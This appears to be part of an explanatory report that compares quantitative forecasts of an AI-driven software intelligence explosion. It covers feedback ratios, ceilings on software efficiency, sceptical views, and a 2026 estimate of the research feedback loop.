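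The last column of the table shows what each ratio means in practice, assuming the first doubling takes one month and the ratio never changes.

| Model | r | Ratio | Months until the multiplier has risen a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 takeoff forecast | 2.77 and 1.56, at different points | 0.64 and 0.78 | 2.8 to 4.2 |
| Forethought, median | 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 |
| AI Futures Model, median in December 2025 | 0.79 | 1.2 | 27 |

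The medians fall on both sides of 1, but the underlying ranges overlap a lot. The ratio is below 1 in 58 percent of Forethought's draws and below 0.7 in about 25 percent. In the AI Futures Model's simulations, it is below 1 in 38 percent and below 0.7 in about 17 percent. By August 2026, Kokotajlo's own estimates implied a ratio of roughly 0.89, the same as Forethought's median, although the two groups started from quite different evidence.

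The figures for AI 2027 are the least reliable, because Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated multipliers and human-only times separately instead of deriving both from one equation. Their guesses about human-only years implied an r of about 4, which would make each doubling take 0.59 times as long as the last. Their milestone table implies a much milder acceleration. Dividing each stage's median length by the number of times the multiplier doubles in it gives an average of 47 days per doubling in the first stage, 33 in the second and 19 in the third, so each doubling takes between 0.85 and 0.9 times as long as the last. The forecast can therefore look far more explosive than Forethought's median or almost identical to it, depending on which estimates are used.

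### What the ratio leaves out

The ratio doesn't include the length of the first doubling. In Forethought's median case, the multiplier first doubles in about five weeks, because software starts out doubling every 11 days and has to double a little over three times for the multiplier to double once. A model with a worse ratio but a shorter first doubling can stay ahead for a long time.

It also leaves out growing compute and further gains from coding. Kokotajlo and colleagues say these two factors make takeoff faster in the AI Futures Model than it would be in the AI 2027 forecast at the same ratio. They think growing compute also makes the new model "less 'binary'", with lower probabilities for both very fast and very slow takeoffs. The earlier forecast held compute fixed, so a company whose software feedback loop was too weak had no compute growth to compensate.

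Forethought compared complete runs of its model with AI 2027 and made a rough estimate of about a 20 percent chance that the intelligence explosion would be faster than AI 2027's median.

The formula also relies on an equation that economists wrote for whole economies, where the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. Modellers are applying it to a workforce that might grow a thousandfold in a year. If the ratio stays constant at any value below 1, the multiplier reaches infinity on a definite date, so a model in which progress accelerates also needs a limit.

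### Where the models put the limit

The two older task models cap software efficiency, GATE at 10,000 times today's level and the Full Takeoff Model at a trillion times by default. Some of that gain happens before AI can do all the research. In a version of its model that includes the years before full automation, Forethought allows for a thousandfold software gain in those years. If that is right, only a tenfold gain remains afterwards under GATE's cap, compared with a billionfold gain under the Full Takeoff Model's.

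Forethought estimates that the limit is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above full automation. It reaches this range in two steps, with human learning as the intermediate point.

The first step is the gap in training efficiency between the AI and a person. A human lifetime of learning takes roughly 10^24 operations. If the first AI to fully automate research needs 10^28 operations to train and then works as efficiently as a human expert, its training is 10,000 times less efficient than a person's. Forethought allows for a gap of 2 to 6 orders of magnitude.

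The second step is the gap between human learning and the best possible learning:

| Improvement over human learning | Estimated gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Enough data for a brain of that size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Studying only relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Going beyond the normal variation between people | 3 to 10 times |
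| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 times |

The first row has the widest range and the most explicit calculation. The brain has about 10^14 synapses, but a person who takes in one piece of data per second for 30 years receives about 10^9 pieces. A rule of thumb for language models is to use about 20 pieces of data per adjustable parameter. If synapses count as parameters, people get around two million times less data than the rule calls for. A smaller brain with more data could then learn as much with roughly 30,000 times less computation. This assumes that brains follow the same rule as language models, and nobody knows whether they do.

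Multiplying all the rows gives 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Forethought cut the upper figure to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and some of the gains might overlap. Adding the first step gives the range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

The comparison with people is the stronger half of the argument, since human brains show that more efficient learning is physically possible. The second half consists mostly of multiplying seven guesses, which produces a very wide range. Forethought also acknowledges that gains of this size would be much larger than any in the historical record. The largest it cites is a hundredfold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2.

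The ceiling affects progress long before software reaches it, because r falls along the way. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance, but if it starts at 2.4, it does so only after more than half. Forethought says the assumption of a steady decline could be wrong in either direction. Returns might worsen much earlier if the remaining improvements need enormous experiments, or they might hold up until software is within a factor of ten of the limit.

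The AI Futures Model limits taste instead. Once taste stops improving, a company's research effort stays constant if its compute is fixed and it gets no further gains from coding. Software efficiency can still rise, but with β at 0.315, each doubling takes 24 percent longer than the last. Progress therefore slows but never stops, and more compute speeds it up again. Kokotajlo and colleagues ignore the limit on taste when they calculate their ratio because it usually makes little difference before superintelligence.

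AI 2027 has no ceiling on its progress multiplier. Each further advance would take humans more years than the last, but the multiplier also rises, and the scenario ends before a limit would matter much.

### The same run with three ceilings

The next table applies Forethought's rule with three ceilings. In every case, full automation makes software progress eight times faster and p is 0.3. Each entry shows how much overall AI progress the company makes in the first year after full automation, measured in years of progress at the recent rate.

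| Starting value of r | Ceiling 6 years of progress away | Ceiling 11 years away | Ceiling 16 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| 2.4 | 5.8 | 10.3 | 14.6 |

In the median case, moving the ceiling from 6 to 16 years of progress away adds less than two years to the progress the company makes in a year. The company is still well short of the ceiling by then, and the ceiling affects its progress only through the gradual fall in r. If r starts at 2.4, the company uses up more than 90 percent of the available room within the year, wherever the ceiling is, so the forecast depends almost entirely on the modeller's guess about the ceiling.

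In the fastest of these runs, with r at 2.4 and the ceiling 16 years away, software efficiency at one point doubles in less than an hour. Hardly any useful experiment on a frontier model finishes that quickly, let alone a training run. The equations allow this because the ceiling on efficiency limits the total amount of progress, not its speed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a July 2026 Epoch AI report on a related problem by Phil Trammell, one of Cunningham's co-authors. According to the report's title, parallelization constraints "could delay a technological singularity" even after AI has automated research.

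### The case for a gain of less than tenfold

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect much less from AI research than the other modellers do. In their 2025 Epoch AI essay, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they argue that AI will raise economic growth mainly by doing ordinary jobs throughout the economy. According to *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?*, a summary and critique of the essay, one of their reasons is that research and development has historically contributed only about 20 percent of growth in labour productivity.

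That argument is about the economy, and it could be true even if AI software improved explosively. According to Forethought, Erdil and Barnett doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, also by Erdil, rejects a sudden acceleration from software alone because research needs compute for experiments and data from the real world. Erdil thinks companies would run short of both long before they reached any theoretical limit on software.

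Forethought replies directly only that its model predicts at least several orders of magnitude. In the median case, the first tenfold gain takes less than three months. But the two sides may be closer than this suggests. The median r falls below 1 after a sixth of the distance to a ceiling 11 orders of magnitude away, so progress accelerates for less than two orders of magnitude and then begins to slow. Erdil and Barnett differ from the median forecast by less than a factor of ten if they mean that acceleration will end after a tenfold gain, but by much more if they mean that fast progress will end then too.

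The comparison with human learning is a good argument against the view that software is already near its limits, but a weaker one against Erdil, who can accept that software a million times as efficient is possible and still doubt that a company could find it without more chips. Davidson's observation that software kept improving while companies ran about the same number of frontier-sized experiments is more relevant to that doubt, though those experiments kept getting larger.

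Cunningham and colleagues describe a mechanism that would support the sceptics. Some algorithms help only when a company has enough training compute to exploit them. In an extreme version,

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Suppose T stays at 100. Raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, and raising it any further achieves nothing. The company's chips have become the ceiling on its software.

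Gundlach and colleagues found that training algorithms had improved about 2.5-fold a year for frontier-sized models but only 1.5-fold a year for small ones, so past software progress depended partly on growing compute. Forethought had already lowered its estimate of r from 3 to 1.7 for much the same reason. But researchers may have found algorithms suited to larger and larger computers because they expected to have them, and they could look for other kinds if compute stopped growing.

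### An estimate of the feedback loop in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues also tried to estimate how strong the feedback loop already is. They multiply three quantities:

- The return to research is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They take both to have been tripling each year, so the return is 1.
- The response of capability to software comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points.
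- The response of research to capability is how much an extra point on the index raises research effort.

Progress can accelerate without more people or chips only if the product exceeds 1, which requires each point to add at least 15 percent to research effort. A full doubling of software adds 4.5 points, so at 15 percent a point, research effort also doubles.

The third quantity is harder to estimate than the others. Cunningham and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to programmers was still in doubt. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold increase in productivity. That works out to about 9 percent per point, compounded, which is well below the threshold.

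The product of the three quantities is r, so their result can be put on the common scale. It gives an r of about 0.59 and a ratio of 1.6, compared with 1.2 for the AI Futures Model's December median. But the two figures apply to different times. Cunningham's is for companies that still depend on human researchers, and it is only weak evidence of what r will be after full automation.

Even 9 percent may be too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their productivity, and labour is only one part of research effort. The engineers were also describing Claude Mythos Preview, not the model that supplied the 16 points. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would imply 2 to 4 percent per point.

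The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of software progress, including one of tenfold a year. If they had used that estimate and left research effort at threefold growth, the return to research would have been 2.1 and the threshold about 7 percent, and the feedback loop would already be strong enough. Research effort has probably grown faster lately, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

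The average over 16 points also hides any recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the latest nine points, those nine would have barely met the 15 percent threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is increasing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

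Their estimate covers only the software loop. A better model also earns more money, which pays for data and for more compute to train models, run experiments and run AI researchers. Their equations add the strengths of these loops together, so the economic loops could supply the missing 0.41. They haven't yet estimated how strong the economic loops are, and they expect those loops to work more slowly than the software loop.

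Crossing the threshold might also produce only what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if that process no longer needs any compute, training is only twice as efficient as before. Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already uses 50 percent of the chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed.

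They expect AI to help most where it can easily check results, such as in making models run faster, and less in designing new architectures. This could lead to a narrow acceleration, in which AI rapidly gets better at optimizing algorithms while its other abilities improve much more slowly. A model that represents software efficiency with a single variable can't distinguish this from a general intelligence explosion.
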